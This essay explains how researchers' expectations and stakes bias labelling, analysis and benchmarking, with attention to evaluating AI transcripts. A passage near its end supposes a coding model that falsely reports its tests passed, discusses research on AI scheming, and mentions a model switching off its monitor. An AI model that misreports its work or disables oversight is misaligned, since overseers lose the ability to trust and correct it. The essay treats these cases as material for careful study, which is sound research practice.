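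A third experiment shows how hard it can be to predict where bias will enter. Keaney, Jones and Mulder (2024), in *An undergraduate classroom experiment illustrates an effect of observer bias*, told some students that a flock of pigeons was starving and others that it was overfed, then showed everyone the same 62-second video. The researchers expected estimates of the share of birds feeding to be subjective and counts of one bird's pecks to be fairly objective. They found no bias in the estimates, but they did find it in the peck counts. Students who said they expected hungry birds recorded about 11.4 pecks a minute, and those who expected full birds recorded about 4.1 fewer. The likely reason is that students chose which pigeons to watch and picked ones that were feeding. Randomly sampled birds averaged only 1.3 pecks a minute.

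However, this result appears only when the researchers group the students by the expectation they stated, and 24 of the 81 stated the opposite of what their briefing implied. The students did not differ detectably when grouped by their randomly assigned briefing. The researchers also asked about expectations after the count, so watching a busy pigeon may have led a student to remember expecting a hungry one.

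The best-known experiments in this field are from the early 1960s, when the psychologists Robert Rosenthal and Kermit Fode gave 12 students five ordinary rats each. They told half the students that their rats came from a line bred for brightness in mazes, and the other half that theirs came from a dull line. Rosenthal and Jacobson (1968), in *Teacher Expectations for the Disadvantaged*, recall that the "bright" rats did better from the outset, while some "dull" ones would not leave the starting position. But students with "bright" rats also reported handling them more, and more gently, so those rats may really have run better. The experiment therefore doesn't isolate errors of observation.

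For corpus work, that distinction separates finished transcripts from live conversations. A reader's hopes can't change a stored transcript, but a chatbot in a live conversation responds to its user, as in Lee's 86-turn conversation. A user who expects evasion may ask questions that produce it, and blind labelling afterwards can't undo that effect.

### Expecting a result and wanting it

A stake concerns what people want, but most of these experiments changed what people expected. The evidence on wants is sparser and more surprising. Rosenthal (1963), in *On the Social Psychology of the Psychological Experiment*, points out that all the students in the rat studies wanted their animals to learn quickly so that they could finish the exercise. Those who expected dull rats still got poor results, which suggests that expectation had the stronger effect.

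In related experiments, students collected other people's ratings of photographs. The median correlation between the ratings students expected and those they obtained was 0.43 in groups that received little or no pay and no explicit instruction to bias their results. It was −0.21 in groups with a larger incentive or more explicit instructions to bias. Rosenthal's explanation is that people who feel bribed may shift their results away from what they expected, out of independence or scientific integrity.

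Born knows of no systematic study of whether a stronger desire for a result produces a stronger bias. The closest evidence comes from the hen trial, where students with more favourable opinions of organic farming showed a larger bias. Readers can therefore use a declared stake to decide where to look for bias, but not to estimate its size, and they may even misjudge its direction if a researcher anxious to seem fair overcorrects. Blinding prevents both favouritism and overcorrection, because the labeller doesn't know which label helps the hypothesis.

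Introspection is a poor substitute for blind labelling. At the end of one study, Rosenthal told the students that the "dull" rats were ordinary. The students who had trained those rats found it interesting that the others had been fooled, but insisted that their own rat really was dull.

### Two authors who expected to be annoyed

In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (October 2026) used blind labelling to study whether uses of the phrase "rather than" in language-technology papers annoy readers. The phrase had become about seven times as frequent since 2019, and they suspected that language models were responsible. Two of the authors, A1 and A2, did the labelling, and both expected the 2026 passages to annoy them more.

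The annotators labelled 1,000 passages: 248 from 2019 papers, 652 from 2026 papers and 100 from 2026 papers that used the phrase especially often. A web page showed one passage at a time, with the phrase highlighted and a sentence of context on either side. The page hid the source, and each annotator worked alone and saw the passages in a different random order. They were instructed to mark a use as annoying if it annoyed them for any reason.

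A1 found 11.5% of the 2026 uses annoying, and A2 found 8.3%. For 2019 the figures were 1.6% and 0%. But the two seldom agreed on which uses were annoying. A1 marked 91 passages in all and A2 marked 66, but they both marked only 19 of the same passages, and their kappa was 0.18.

In many studies, a kappa that low would be a reason to discard the labels. These labels are weak evidence about whether any particular sentence is annoying, because that varies with the reader. But they do support the comparison between years, because two people with largely different triggers both reacted more to the newer papers. In the flattery example, by contrast, agreement was high but the difference was false.

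To find out how much of the disagreement was inconsistency, the researchers took 40 passages from early in each annotator's order in each batch and showed them again later under new identifiers. A1 gave the same label 76% of the time and A2 84%, and few repeats changed into or out of "annoying". Each annotator was fairly consistent about what annoyed them, so most of the disagreement reflects a difference between the two people. Like Kwon's relabelling, however, hidden repeats can't detect a stable bias.

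They can reveal drift, which is a change in an annotator's standards as the work goes on. A1 reported becoming more sensitive to the phrase over time, and the researchers also compared the batches for this reason. Shuffling gives some protection in any case, because when old and new passages arrive in random order, growing irritation raises the rates for both. Had A1 labelled all the 2019 passages first, the same irritation would have looked like a difference between years.

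### One person making both judgements

The researchers also suspected that the annoying uses often reject a straw man, a position that no competent researcher would defend. To test this, they took 121 of the 2026 passages that A1 had labelled, and four people coded whether the rejected alternative was a straw man. The coders did not see the annoyance labels. The table shows the share each person coded as straw men, split by A1's earlier verdict and excluding unclear cases.

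| Who coded the straw men | Uses that annoyed A1 | Uses that A1 found legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 71% | 12% |
| A2 | 14% | 3% |
| A3 | 48% | 31% |
| A4 | 15% | 7% |

The gap is 59 points in A1's codes. The other three people's codes average 28% and 12%, a gap of 16 points. All four people's codes show a gap in the same direction, so there is probably a real association, but A1's figures make it look several times as strong as the others' do.

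The extra may be there because A1 had one reaction to each passage and recorded it twice under different names. Or A1 may have a personal idea of what a straw man is, and passages that fit it may really be what annoys A1. We can't tell from the figures which explanation is right, and under either one A1's second judgement adds little independent information. Zamaraeva and colleagues published the same-person comparison but refused to count it as evidence.

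The pattern is less clear for A2's annoyance labels. A2's own codes gave 36% against 4%, and the average of the other three people's codes gave 56% against 22%, which is about the same gap. But A2 had found only 11 of the coded passages annoying, so these figures are very uncertain.

Hiding the earlier labels from A1 could not solve the problem, because A1 had already formed an opinion of the passages. When a finding relates two judgements, different people should make them. The instructions can also link the judgements. The annotation page originally illustrated "annoying" with a sentence that rejected something nobody would choose, and the researchers acknowledge that this may have drawn the annotators' attention to straw men.

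### How to blind text labelling

The builder first has to identify the facts that would reveal to an annotator which label favours the hypothesis. For AI transcripts, these usually include the model's name, the date, the experimental condition and any verdict from an automatic tool. File names, system prompts and the order of the items can also reveal them. A script, or a colleague who will not label anything, then removes these facts, gives each item a random identifier and stores the key separately. The items from all groups go into one shuffled list, with some deliberately repeated. Annotators submit all their labels before anyone uses the key.

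Blinding is hard when a label depends on context. A label such as "sycophantic" may depend on the preceding turns, and those turns may identify the model. The "rather than" annotators saw only one sentence on each side, which is enough for a question about phrasing but not for one about a long conversation. Partial blinding still helps when an annotator can't be blind to everything. *Reporting animal research*, which explains a set of reporting guidelines for animal experiments, notes that researchers can always conduct at least some stages blind, and asks them to state who knew the group allocation at each stage.

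Builders also remember their own material. Someone who spent a year collecting transcripts may recognise one from its first line, so removing the model's name does little to blind them. An annotator who has never seen the corpus is the better choice.

Blinding annotators to a message's source also requires more than one kind of source. In the delusion study, Moore and colleagues' annotators had not seen the language model's answers, but they knew that every message came from the logs of people with delusional conversations. That knowledge may have made them readier to see delusion in every message. One remedy would be to mix in unmarked messages from ordinary conversations, so that annotators could not assume that any given message came from a troubled user.

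Even perfect blinding doesn't change how strict a reader is overall, and that strictness can affect the measured gap between groups. Suppose two groups each have 10% clear positives, but 20% of items are ambiguous in the first and only 5% in the second. A strict reader who calls a fifth of the ambiguous items positive finds 14% against 11%. An eager reader who calls four-fifths of them positive finds 26% against 14%. Both are blind and treat the groups alike, yet the strict reader reports a gap of three points and the eager reader a gap of twelve. Zamaraeva and colleagues note a risk of this kind in their own study, where the annotators could not apply their expectation to particular passages but may have been more alert to the phrase overall because of it. A clearer codebook reduces this problem by making fewer items ambiguous.

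### When the text gives its source away

Names are easy to delete, but a passage's style and content can still reveal its source. Chatbots have favourite phrases and formats, and a passage that mentions a recent model can't come from 2019. File processing can also leave clues. Zamaraeva and colleagues extracted the 2019 papers from PDFs and the 2026 papers from source files, which may leave different artefacts in the text.

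A direct way to test whether labelling is blind is to ask annotators to guess the source of each item. With two equally common sources, random guessing gives about 50 correct answers in 100, with a standard error of 5, so 60 or more would suggest that annotators are picking up information about the source. But the result is ambiguous if they have just labelled the same items, because someone who marked a passage as flattering may for that reason guess that it came from the chatbot with a reputation for flattery.

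Zamaraeva and colleagues largely avoided this. They showed annotators A1 and A2 other short passages from the same papers, most of them without the construction under study, and asked whether a person or a language model had written each one. A1 leaned towards a language model for 47% of the 2026 passages and 7% of the 2019 ones, and A2 for 27% and 0%. There were only 14 passages from 2019, but the difference is large enough to suggest that the annotators could partly tell which period a text came from, and that the blinding was therefore incomplete.

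The leak may have affected the labels. Across 125 papers, A1's suspicion that a language model had written a paper was unrelated to how often A1 found its uses annoying (a correlation of −0.01). For A2, the correlation was weak (0.18). Suspicion therefore probably doesn't explain A1's result, but it may explain part of A2's. Most of these papers were from 2026, so the correlations mainly show whether suspicion mattered among recent papers and are weaker evidence about the comparison with 2019.

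Two other readers, A3 and A5, who had not judged annoyance, made similar guesses about 303 passages. Neither could distinguish GPT-written passages from 2019 passages better than chance. Yet both treated "rather than" as a sign of machine writing. Among 2019 passages, A3 suspected a language model in 41% of those with the phrase and 21% of those without it. The figures for A5 were 24% and 11%. An annotator can therefore act on a wrong belief about the source, and a test that counts only correct guesses would not detect this. Every guess is worth recording, along with the annotator's confidence.

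A failed blinding test is a sign that the labels may be biased, but it doesn't fix them. According to *Blinding in Clinical Trials*, no analytical technique can reliably correct for the bias once it is present. The remaining options are to hide more information from the annotators and label again, to find annotators who don't know the hypothesis, or to report the labels as non-blind.

### An owner's labels and a volunteer's

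*Reliability check on my own dataset's annotation layer*, by leventbulut, describes a small corpus of Turkish stories with machine-made labels for six features of each scene. Nobody had compared those labels with human judgement. The corpus's owner, who had also written the labelling rules, first labelled 120 scenes without seeing the machine's answers. The owner noticed that their own criterion had still drifted partway through, which blinding could not prevent.

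For the next check, an independent volunteer labelled 100 different scenes, and the owner locked those labels before running any automatic labeller. This kept the owner's judgement out of the human labels and prevented anyone from adjusting them after seeing the automatic ones. The results were poor. One rule covers scenes that turn an abstract state into a concrete physical detail. The volunteer found 9 such scenes, while five automatic labellers, four of them language models, found between 0 and 78.

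Raw agreement could have hidden the failure. The best labeller agreed with the volunteer on 84.5% of labels across the six rules. The volunteer had marked the features as present in 0, 1, 9, 96, 99 and 44 of the 100 scenes, so someone who gave the more common answer for each rule, without reading the scenes, would have agreed on about 90%. leventbulut concludes that the check had effectively not tested four of the six rules.

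Each study had only one human labeller, so the owner could not tell whether the machines had failed to apply a sound rule or the rule was too vague for anyone to apply consistently. The drift in the first check is some evidence that the rule was vague. leventbulut published the scenes, definitions and locked labels, and asked for a second independent person to label the scenes.

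## How a stake shapes the analysis and the reading of results

After a team has finished labelling its data, it can still analyse the labels in many ways. Suppose a team has scored transcripts from its new chatbot, an older version and a competitor's chatbot for flattery, on a scale from 0 to 10. The team can keep very short conversations or drop them. It can set the minimum score for flattery at 6, 7 or 8, and it can merge "excessive praise" with "agreeing with a false claim" or keep them separate. It can analyse every conversation or only those in which the user asks for advice, report a rate per message or per conversation, and compare the new chatbot with the older version or with the competitor's. That makes 2 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 96 possible analyses, and a reviewer might accept any of them.

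Such choices can change what a number means. In the delusion study, a rate per message gives most weight to the people with the longest logs, while an average over the 19 participants would count each person equally. Both measures are defensible, and a team with a stake can choose the one that gives the result it prefers without intending to mislead.

### One analysis, chosen after seeing the data

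Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme less than 5% of the time. In *The garden of forking paths*, Gelman and Loken (2013) describe a problem with such results that arises when a researcher runs only one reasonable analysis, but chooses it after looking at the data and would have chosen a different one if the data had looked different. They argue that this is more common and harder to notice than "fishing", which people who distrust such results often suspect, where a researcher runs many analyses and publishes the best.

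In simplified notation, let *y* be the data, *c* the analytic choices and *T* the test. A researcher who fixes the choices in advance computes *T*(*y*; *c*). Gelman and Loken describe a researcher whose choices depend on the data, and who therefore computes *T*(*y*; *c*(*y*)). The 5% limit on false positives holds only when the choices are fixed in advance.

Suppose two chatbots flatter equally often and the corpus covers five topics of equal size. The team sees on a chart that the gap between the chatbots is widest for medical questions, thinks of a plausible reason and tests only that topic. If the topics are independent, the chance that at least one shows a significant gap at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. A team that always tests the widest gap will find a significant one whenever it exists, so its single test has a false-positive rate of about 23%.

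Gelman and Loken discuss a study linking men's arm circumference and social class to their views on redistributing wealth. The effect was not significant in the American sample when the researchers used the scale from their Danish sample. They then removed two questions that correlated poorly with the rest, and the effect became significant. Gelman and Loken accept that the removal may make perfect sense, but it depended on the data. AI researchers make a similar choice when they drop codebook entries with low kappa. Dropping them is much safer before anyone has seen the results.

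*Forking paths come from choices in data processing* (2018), a post on Gelman's blog, opens with an objection from economics student Michael Wiebe, who asks whether forking paths are just multiple testing. The arithmetic is similar, but a researcher who has run 20 tests can count them and correct for the number. With forking paths, the researcher has not run the other tests and may be unable to list them. Researchers can therefore say truthfully that they ran one analysis and still be wrong about its error rate. Fixing the analysis plan in advance removes the problem. Gelman and Loken point out that it also matters less when real differences are large and measurements are precise.

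### The best of ten

Deliberate or careless selection has a gain that we can calculate. Suppose a builder tests *N* equally good versions of a system and reports the best score. Each score is the same true ability plus independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. The best score then exceeds the true ability by σ*e*ₙ on average, where

*e*ₙ = ∫ *x* · *N* · *f*(*x*) · *F*(*x*)^(*N*−1) d*x*

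Here *f* is the density of the standard normal distribution and *F*(*x*) is the probability that one draw falls below *x*. For ten versions, the gain is about 1.54 standard deviations. The common shortcut √(2 ln *N*) is an upper bound that approaches the true value slowly. For ten versions it gives 2.15, about 40% too high.

| Versions tried | Average gain of the best, in standard deviations | √(2 ln *N*) |
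|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.18 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.79 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.72 |

If a system's true accuracy is 70%, its score on a 500-question test has a standard deviation of about two percentage points. The highest score among ten such systems would average about 73.2%, but the system with that score would average 70% on new questions.

That figure is too high if all ten versions answer the same questions, because the same questions will tend to be easy for all of them. If the correlation between any two versions' scores is ρ, the gain is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). A correlation of 0.75 halves the gain, to about 1.6 points. That would still decide many close comparisons, especially if the builder tries ten prompts for their own system and one for the competitor's. Readers can allow for the gain only if the builder reports how many versions they tried.

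### Many teams, one data set

Researchers have measured how much analytic choices matter by giving many teams the same data. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues, 2018), 29 teams with 61 analysts examined whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. The data covered 146,028 player-referee pairs. Every team started with the same skin-tone labels, which two raters had coded from photographs without knowing the research question.

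The teams used 21 different combinations of control variables. Their odds ratios ran from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. A ratio above 1 means that darker-skinned players received more red cards. Twenty teams found a significant effect in that direction and nine found no significant effect. Neither the analysts' expertise nor other analysts' ratings of their methods explained much of the spread.

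The range overstates how much the teams disagreed. Twenty-four of the 29 estimates lie between 1.02 and 1.48, and the highest has a confidence interval from 0.11 to 78.66. Auspurg and Brüderl (2021), in *Has the Credibility of the Social Sciences Been Credibly Destroyed?*, reanalysed the data and attributed the disagreement to the research question, which teams had interpreted differently. For instance, a team that adjusts for a player's position is answering a different question from a team that compares all players. Auspurg and Brüderl found that results varied only within a narrow range when the question was precisely defined.

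Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022), in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, gave 73 teams international survey data and asked them to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. They promised co-authorship to every researcher who finished, whatever the result. The teams submitted their analysis plans before running their models, and 71 teams produced 1,253 estimates. A little over half of the estimates were not significantly different from zero, about a quarter were significantly negative and 16.9% were significantly positive. Some teams drew a separate conclusion for each of two measures of immigration, which brought the total to 89 conclusions. Of these, 54 rejected the hypothesis, 23 supported it and 12 held that the data could not test it.

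Breznau and colleagues catalogued 107 common decisions and team characteristics but could not explain 95.2% of the variation in the estimates. Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, replied that the project had tested several hypotheses at once, since teams could combine different measures of immigration with six policy questions. Engzell added that most results were close to zero and that much of the variation was between models from the same team. In *Reply to Engzell* (Breznau and Rinke, 2023), the project's leaders answered that they had wanted to reproduce a common situation in social science, where researchers have a hypothesis and some data that might suit it, rather than find the best possible test. Mathur, Covington and VanderWeele (2023) criticized the project in *Variation across analysts in statistical significance, yet consistently small effect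 sizes*, and its leaders conceded in *Reply to Mathur et al* that they should have paid more attention to effect sizes.

Both projects used questions that left analysts many choices, so they may exaggerate how much results usually vary between analysts. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, published in *Nature*, avoids this by starting from a stratified random sample of 100 published studies. At least five independent analysts re-examined one claim from each study, and 74% of the 504 reanalyses reached the original conclusion. Another 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite. Every analyst reached the original conclusion for 34 of the 100 claims.

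The average effect was 0.73 standard deviations in the original analyses and 0.49 in the reanalyses. The original authors may have favoured large effects, the reanalysts may have favoured small ones, or both. Selection could also produce a gap even if neither group favoured a result. The project chose only claims that the original authors had supported, and an analysis is more likely to support a claim and be published if its arbitrary choices happened to enlarge the effect.

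### Whether researchers' views predicted their results

A wide spread of estimates leaves room for bias but doesn't prove that any occurred. Silberzahn and colleagues asked team leaders beforehand how likely they thought the red-card effect was. The correlation between that belief and the team's eventual estimate was 0.14, with a confidence interval from −0.25 to 0.49. For beliefs held when the teams submitted their final analyses, the correlation was 0.43. The analysts seem to have changed their minds to fit their results. With 29 teams, however, the study could easily have missed a moderate bias.

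Breznau and colleagues also found no significant link between researchers' views and their estimates. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, reanalysed the same data and disagreed. Before the original analysis, the researchers had said whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. Borjas and Breznau classed 31 teams as pro-immigration, nine as anti-immigration and the rest as moderate. They argue that ideology would act through the teams' modelling choices, so the earlier analysis hid its effect by controlling for those choices.

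Before adjustment, the average estimates differed little, at 0.014 for pro-immigration teams and −0.019 for anti-immigration teams in standardised units. After adjustment for team size, experience and academic discipline, the gap grew to 0.085 (p = 0.008). Combinations of five design decisions accounted for about two-thirds of the adjusted gap. These included whether a team measured immigration as a share of the population or as a yearly flow, and whether it used all the available countries. Other participants, who saw descriptions of the models but no results, rated the moderate teams' designs highest.

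Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, argue that the result depends on a coding error that effectively removed 80 estimates from four teams, all of which contradicted the hypothesis. *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, a commentary on the dispute, explains that each of the four teams was alone in its discipline category. The adjustment for a category with only one team fits that team perfectly, so the team can no longer affect the estimate for ideology. With the disciplines grouped differently, the effect is no longer significant. Auspurg and Brüderl also tried 84 specifications and found no significant effect in 81.

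In their reply, *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* (2026), Borjas and Breznau call the claim of a coding error simply false and stand by their conclusions. They had run 883 specifications and found an effect in 88.2%, using a looser threshold of 10%. Each side can cite a large set of analyses that mostly support its conclusions because it chose which analyses to include.

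The effect is small before adjustment, rests on nine anti-immigration teams and depends on how disciplines are grouped, so it is weak evidence that ideology shaped the estimates and equally weak evidence that a stake in the outcome is harmless. Borjas and Breznau call their analysis exploratory and describe the stakes as low. The teams had not built the data and their co-authorship didn't depend on what they found, whereas builder-evaluators usually have more at stake.

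### When a language model does the labelling

A builder who uses a language model as an annotator must choose a model, a prompt and settings, and each choice can change the labels. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) use the term "LLM hacking" for wrong conclusions that result from such choices, whether or not anyone intended them. Making these choices is similar to selecting an analysis, except that they alter the data before the analysis begins.

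Researchers took 37 labelling tasks from published social science, such as identifying a text's political ideology, that already had human labels. Eighteen language models labelled the same texts under several prompts, producing 13 million labels. The researchers then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups of texts, once with the human labels and again with each set of model labels. They counted a model-based conclusion as wrong when it differed from the human-based one.

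Labels from state-of-the-art models led to wrong conclusions for about 31% of hypotheses, and labels from small models did so for about half. Missed effects were more common than false positives. The risk of a wrong conclusion ranged from 5% for detecting humour to over 65% for some models on ideology and framing, and it approached 70% for results close to the significance threshold. Tasks with high agreement between human annotators were no safer, so a high kappa is no reason to trust a model's labels in the analysis.

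A researcher who wanted a particular answer could nearly always get it by choosing among the tested models and a handful of rephrased prompts. These choices could produce a false positive for 94.4% of the hypotheses with no true effect and hide 98.1% of the true effects. In 68.3% of cases with a true difference, some combination of model and prompt gave a significant result in the wrong direction.

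Prompt choices explained less than 1% of the variation in risk that the researchers could account for, which seems to contradict those figures. The likely explanation is that no style of prompt is reliably safer, but each rephrasing changes the labels slightly, so a builder who tries several can again pick the best of *N* results.

Human labels are the main remedy. The false-positive rate was around 10% with only 100 human labels and no model labels, compared with 30% to 40% when researchers combined human and model labels without a correction. Statistical corrections that use the human labels to adjust for the model's errors reduced false positives to the intended rate but increased missed effects by up to 60 percentage points. Even 1,000 human labels left an overall error risk of about 20%. Baumann and colleagues recommend using only human labels to support claims of a new discovery. They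 also ask researchers to register the model and prompt in advance and report every combination they tried.

Such advice is needed because, of the 93 papers they reviewed on labelling with language models, 85 recommended the practice and 48 of those disregarded validation. However, the study treats conclusions from human labels as the truth. If a builder's expectations have shifted the human labels, a model that reproduces those labels will look accurate, and a correction based on them will preserve the shift.

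### From a score to a claim

A correct score can still support the wrong claim. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the concept its users say it measures. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a systematic review of 445 articles on language-model benchmarks from leading conferences, uses intelligence as an example. A model that does well on a benchmark with high construct validity is in some sense intelligent, but if the validity is low, a high score may be irrelevant or misleading. The reviewers warn that low construct validity can misdirect research and policy, and they offer benchmark builders a checklist.

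Psychologists have two standard checks for whether a test measures what it claims to, and *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts them for 56 AI benchmarks. Convergent validity means that models that score high on one reasoning test should also score high on another. Discriminant validity means that scores on the two reasoning tests should track each other more closely than either tracks scores on a test of something else, such as factual recall. If a "reasoning" benchmark ranks models exactly as a trivia quiz does, there is little reason to think it measures reasoning in particular. Discriminant validity is hard to show for AI benchmarks because stronger models tend to do better on almost everything.

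Vague concepts cause the most trouble when they have a weak reading that the data support and a strong reading that people care about. Suppose that in 8% of runs a coding model reports that its program passed every test when the program had failed some. On the weak reading of "deception", the model made false statements, while on the strong reading it was trying to make the user believe something it had represented as false. An evaluator who hopes to raise an alarm can present evidence for the weak reading in the results and then claim the strong one in the abstract. One who hopes to reassure can dismiss the same runs as mistakes. Further tests could help decide between the readings. For example, the strong reading becomes more plausible if the false reports disappear when the model has nothing to gain from them.

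Lee's paper similarly labels a pattern of refusals "learned incapacity", a name that implies a cause. The codebook in the delusion study is more careful here, since its entry on claims of sentience leaves open whether they are true.

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute believe that research on AI "scheming" is repeating the mistakes of 1970s attempts to find out whether apes could master human language. Scheming means covertly and strategically pursuing goals that conflict with what people want from the system. Summerfield and colleagues think the ape researchers attributed human traits to animals too readily, relied too much on anecdotes and description, and lacked a strong theory of what they were looking for. They urge scheming researchers to avoid the same failings.

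The comparison is strongest for claims about a model's goals. "Covertly" and "strategically" describe why a system acted, and a striking transcript may fit several explanations. Without a theory of what each explanation predicts, an evaluator can count almost any odd behaviour as support for such a claim.

But such transcripts are worth taking seriously. One well-documented example is enough to show that a behaviour can occur, and a model that switches off its monitor may do harm whatever the cause. Researchers can also rerun a language model thousands of times while changing one detail of the situation, which they couldn't do with a chimpanzee. These points justify looking for dangerous behaviour and reporting single cases, but claims about how common the behaviour is, or that the model schemed, need the controlled comparisons that reruns make possible.

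### Checking unwelcome results harder

People tend to examine a result more closely when they dislike it, a habit known as asymmetric scrutiny. Borjas and Breznau describe two experiments on it. In one, psychologists reviewed manuscripts that differed only in whether student activists had higher or lower well-being than other students. Left-leaning reviewers rated the version that favoured the activists significantly higher. In the other, Norwegian researchers judged a fictitious study on relations between majority and minority groups, and rated the same design more highly when its conclusion suited left-liberal views.

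Researchers decide when to stop checking their own work. Borjas and Breznau suggest this can produce bias without any intent to mislead, because research takes time and people stop looking for alternatives once they have an appealing result that makes a good story. When a result is unappealing, people keep checking and may find a real mistake.

Correcting labels can bias a result even when every correction is right. Suppose a team has 1,000 labels, of which 50 are wrong. The annotator missed flattery in 25 cases and saw flattery that wasn't there in the other 25. The errors cancel, so the measured rate is correct. The team finds the rate disappointingly low, so it re-reads only the items labelled "not flattery" and fixes all 25 missed cases. Accuracy rises from 95% to 97.5%, but the measured rate is now 2.5 percentage points too high.

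One-sided checks can also bias results against the hypothesis. The delusion researchers re-read only the messages the model had flagged, so they could remove false alarms but not find messages it had missed. Their check could only lower the counts, which is a sensible precaution against overclaiming but doesn't give an unbiased rate.

In the flattery example, the team could instead have re-read a random half of all 1,000 labels. It would have fixed about 25 errors, roughly half in each direction, and the measured rate would have stayed correct on average.

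## How much better results look when builders do the testing

When builders test their own work, their choices of material, labels and analysis can all push the result in the same direction. Researchers have estimated the combined effect by comparing builders' reported results with other people's tests of the same thing. Some of the most useful comparisons come from biology software and tools for predicting violence, where several teams have tested the same products.

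### The self-assessment trap

Norel, Rice and Stolovitzky (2011), in *The self-assessment trap*, surveyed 57 computational biology papers whose authors had tested their own methods. None described its method as good but not the best. Norel and colleagues partly blame journals, which require authors to compare their algorithm with its rivals and so make them "judge, jury and executioner". They also blame selective reporting. Most papers that claimed the best performance used only one or two performance measures, and most methods tested on more than two did not come first on all of them.

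The Simply Statistics blog post *The self-assessment trap* (2011) describes a genomics meeting where several speakers presented programs for matching short DNA fragments to a genome. Every speaker's table ranked the speaker's own program first and one called Bowtie second. The blogger concluded that Bowtie was the best, since the speakers had a reason to favour their own programs but none to favour Bowtie.

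That inference is reasonable but could be wrong. Boulesteix and Eugster (2012) warn in *A plea for neutral comparison studies in computational sciences* that authors spend most of their energy on their own method and may run all the others badly. A program that is easy to install and works well on its default settings could then come second in every comparison without being the best.

A larger paper with the same title, by Boulesteix, Lauer and Eugster (2013), surveys 55 papers that compared methods for sorting data into categories, published in seven journals from 2010 to 2012. Of these, 43 introduced a new method, and none reported that the new method had lost. But only a little over a third said that the new method was better in general. The rest said that it performed about as well as existing ones, with or without some other advantage. The other 12 papers compared only existing methods,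 and five of those named no clear winner. The two kinds of paper used similar numbers of data sets and methods, so the new methods' success did not come from smaller comparisons.

Neither survey can show how much of this is bias. If a field is making progress, new methods should usually beat old ones, and few people write a paper to introduce a method that did worse than existing ones.

### The same two methods, tested by someone else

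In *On the optimistic performance evaluation of newly introduced bioinformatic methods*, Buchka, Hapfelmeier and colleagues (2021) accounted for the possibility that newer methods really are better. They studied methods for cleaning up data from a device that measures chemical marks on DNA. The makers of a new method, B, compare it with an older method, A. Others later compare the same two, either in a study that introduces no new method or while introducing a third method, C. The makers of C want C to win but have no obvious reason to prefer B to A. Any real advantage of B should therefore appear in both comparisons.

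They found 19 such pairs, and the makers ranked their new method above the older one in 18 of them, or 94.7%. In 77 later comparisons by other people, the newer method won 64.3% of the time, with ties counting as half. That figure would have been about 50% if the newer methods were no better, so they were an improvement, but a much smaller one than the makers' papers suggested. Many papers contained several smaller comparisons, and when Buchka and colleagues counted each of these separately, the gap shrank to 83.2% against 61.2%.

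They could not calculate confidence intervals because many of the comparisons share a paper or a method. They recorded only which method won, so the data can't be used to measure how much the makers exaggerated. The person who extracted the results also knew which papers came from the makers and expected those papers to be optimistic. Some of the results were blurred or ambiguous graphs, and that expectation could have influenced how they were labeled.

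### Tools for predicting violence

Courts, prisons and hospitals use standard tools to judge whether someone is likely to offend. A rater scores the person on a list of factors, often from a file, much as a coder applies a codebook to a transcript. The tools' designers can earn money from manuals, training and expert testimony, and they gain recognition when a tool predicts well.

In *Authorship Bias in Violence Risk Assessment?* (2013), Singh, Grann and Fazel pooled 83 studies of nine common tools, with 30,165 people in 104 samples. They measured accuracy with the diagnostic odds ratio, the odds that a tool flagged someone who later offended divided by the odds that it flagged someone who did not. The ratio was 6.22 in studies whose authors included a designer of the tool (95% confidence interval 4.68 to 8.26) and 3.08 in independent studies (2.45 to 3.88).

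Doubling the odds ratio doesn't double the share of offenders a tool flags. If a tool flags half of the people who don't offend, a ratio of 3.08 means that it also flags about 75% of those who do, and a ratio of 6.22 means about 86%. That difference of about 11 percentage points is still large for a decision about someone's liberty.

The two groups of studies tested different mixes of tools. Designers contributed only 12 of the 104 samples, and none of those involved the two tools that made up about a third of the independent samples. One of these two was built to measure personality rather than predict violence. Nine of the designers' 12 samples covered only violent offences, compared with 42% of the independent ones. Part of the gap may therefore reflect what each group chose to test. The gap was also unclear in Singh and colleagues' second analysis, which counted people at moderate risk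 as unflagged.

Earlier reviews had disagreed about whether the effect exists, and those that found little or no effect were written or supervised by people who had designed such tools. One review of three tools found that predictions correlated with outcomes at 0.37 in studies by the tools' authors and 0.28 in independent studies. Co-authors of two of those tools then reanalysed the evidence and found similar accuracy in both groups. A master's thesis supervised by designers of other tools reached a similar conclusion. The co-authors had good reason to redo the work, since the first review had left out unpublished studies and counted some samples twice. But according to Singh and colleagues, they reported no statistical test of their conclusion.

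Researchers discuss the same pattern in psychotherapy trials as "researcher allegiance" and in studies of school programmes as a "developer effect".

### Skill, publication and setting

Builders can get better results than other people for reasons that have little to do with wishful thinking, such as skill. They know which settings suit their method and notice when it has gone wrong. Boulesteix and Eugster point out that skill and bias are hard to separate. One reason is that researchers hunt for programming errors in their own method but tend to accept a poor result from a rival method. They may also unintentionally give the rival poor settings or a variant that experts know to be weak.

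A neutral study needs more than authors with no stake in the results. *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options* (2021) describes ideal neutral authors as equally experienced with all the methods and rational in designing the study. Outsiders who have never used a method may underrate it. Buchka and colleagues' figure of 64.3% may therefore understate how well the new methods perform when experts use them, though it may be a better guide for ordinary users.

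Many neutral studies deal with unequal skill by leaving every method on its default settings. *Meta-analysis of (single-cell method) benchmarks reveals the need for extensibility and interoperability* surveyed 62 comparisons of software for analysing individual cells. In more than 60% of them, the authors were not involved in any of the methods. Two-thirds tested only default settings, which stops anyone from tuning a favourite method but penalises methods that need adjusting to each data set.

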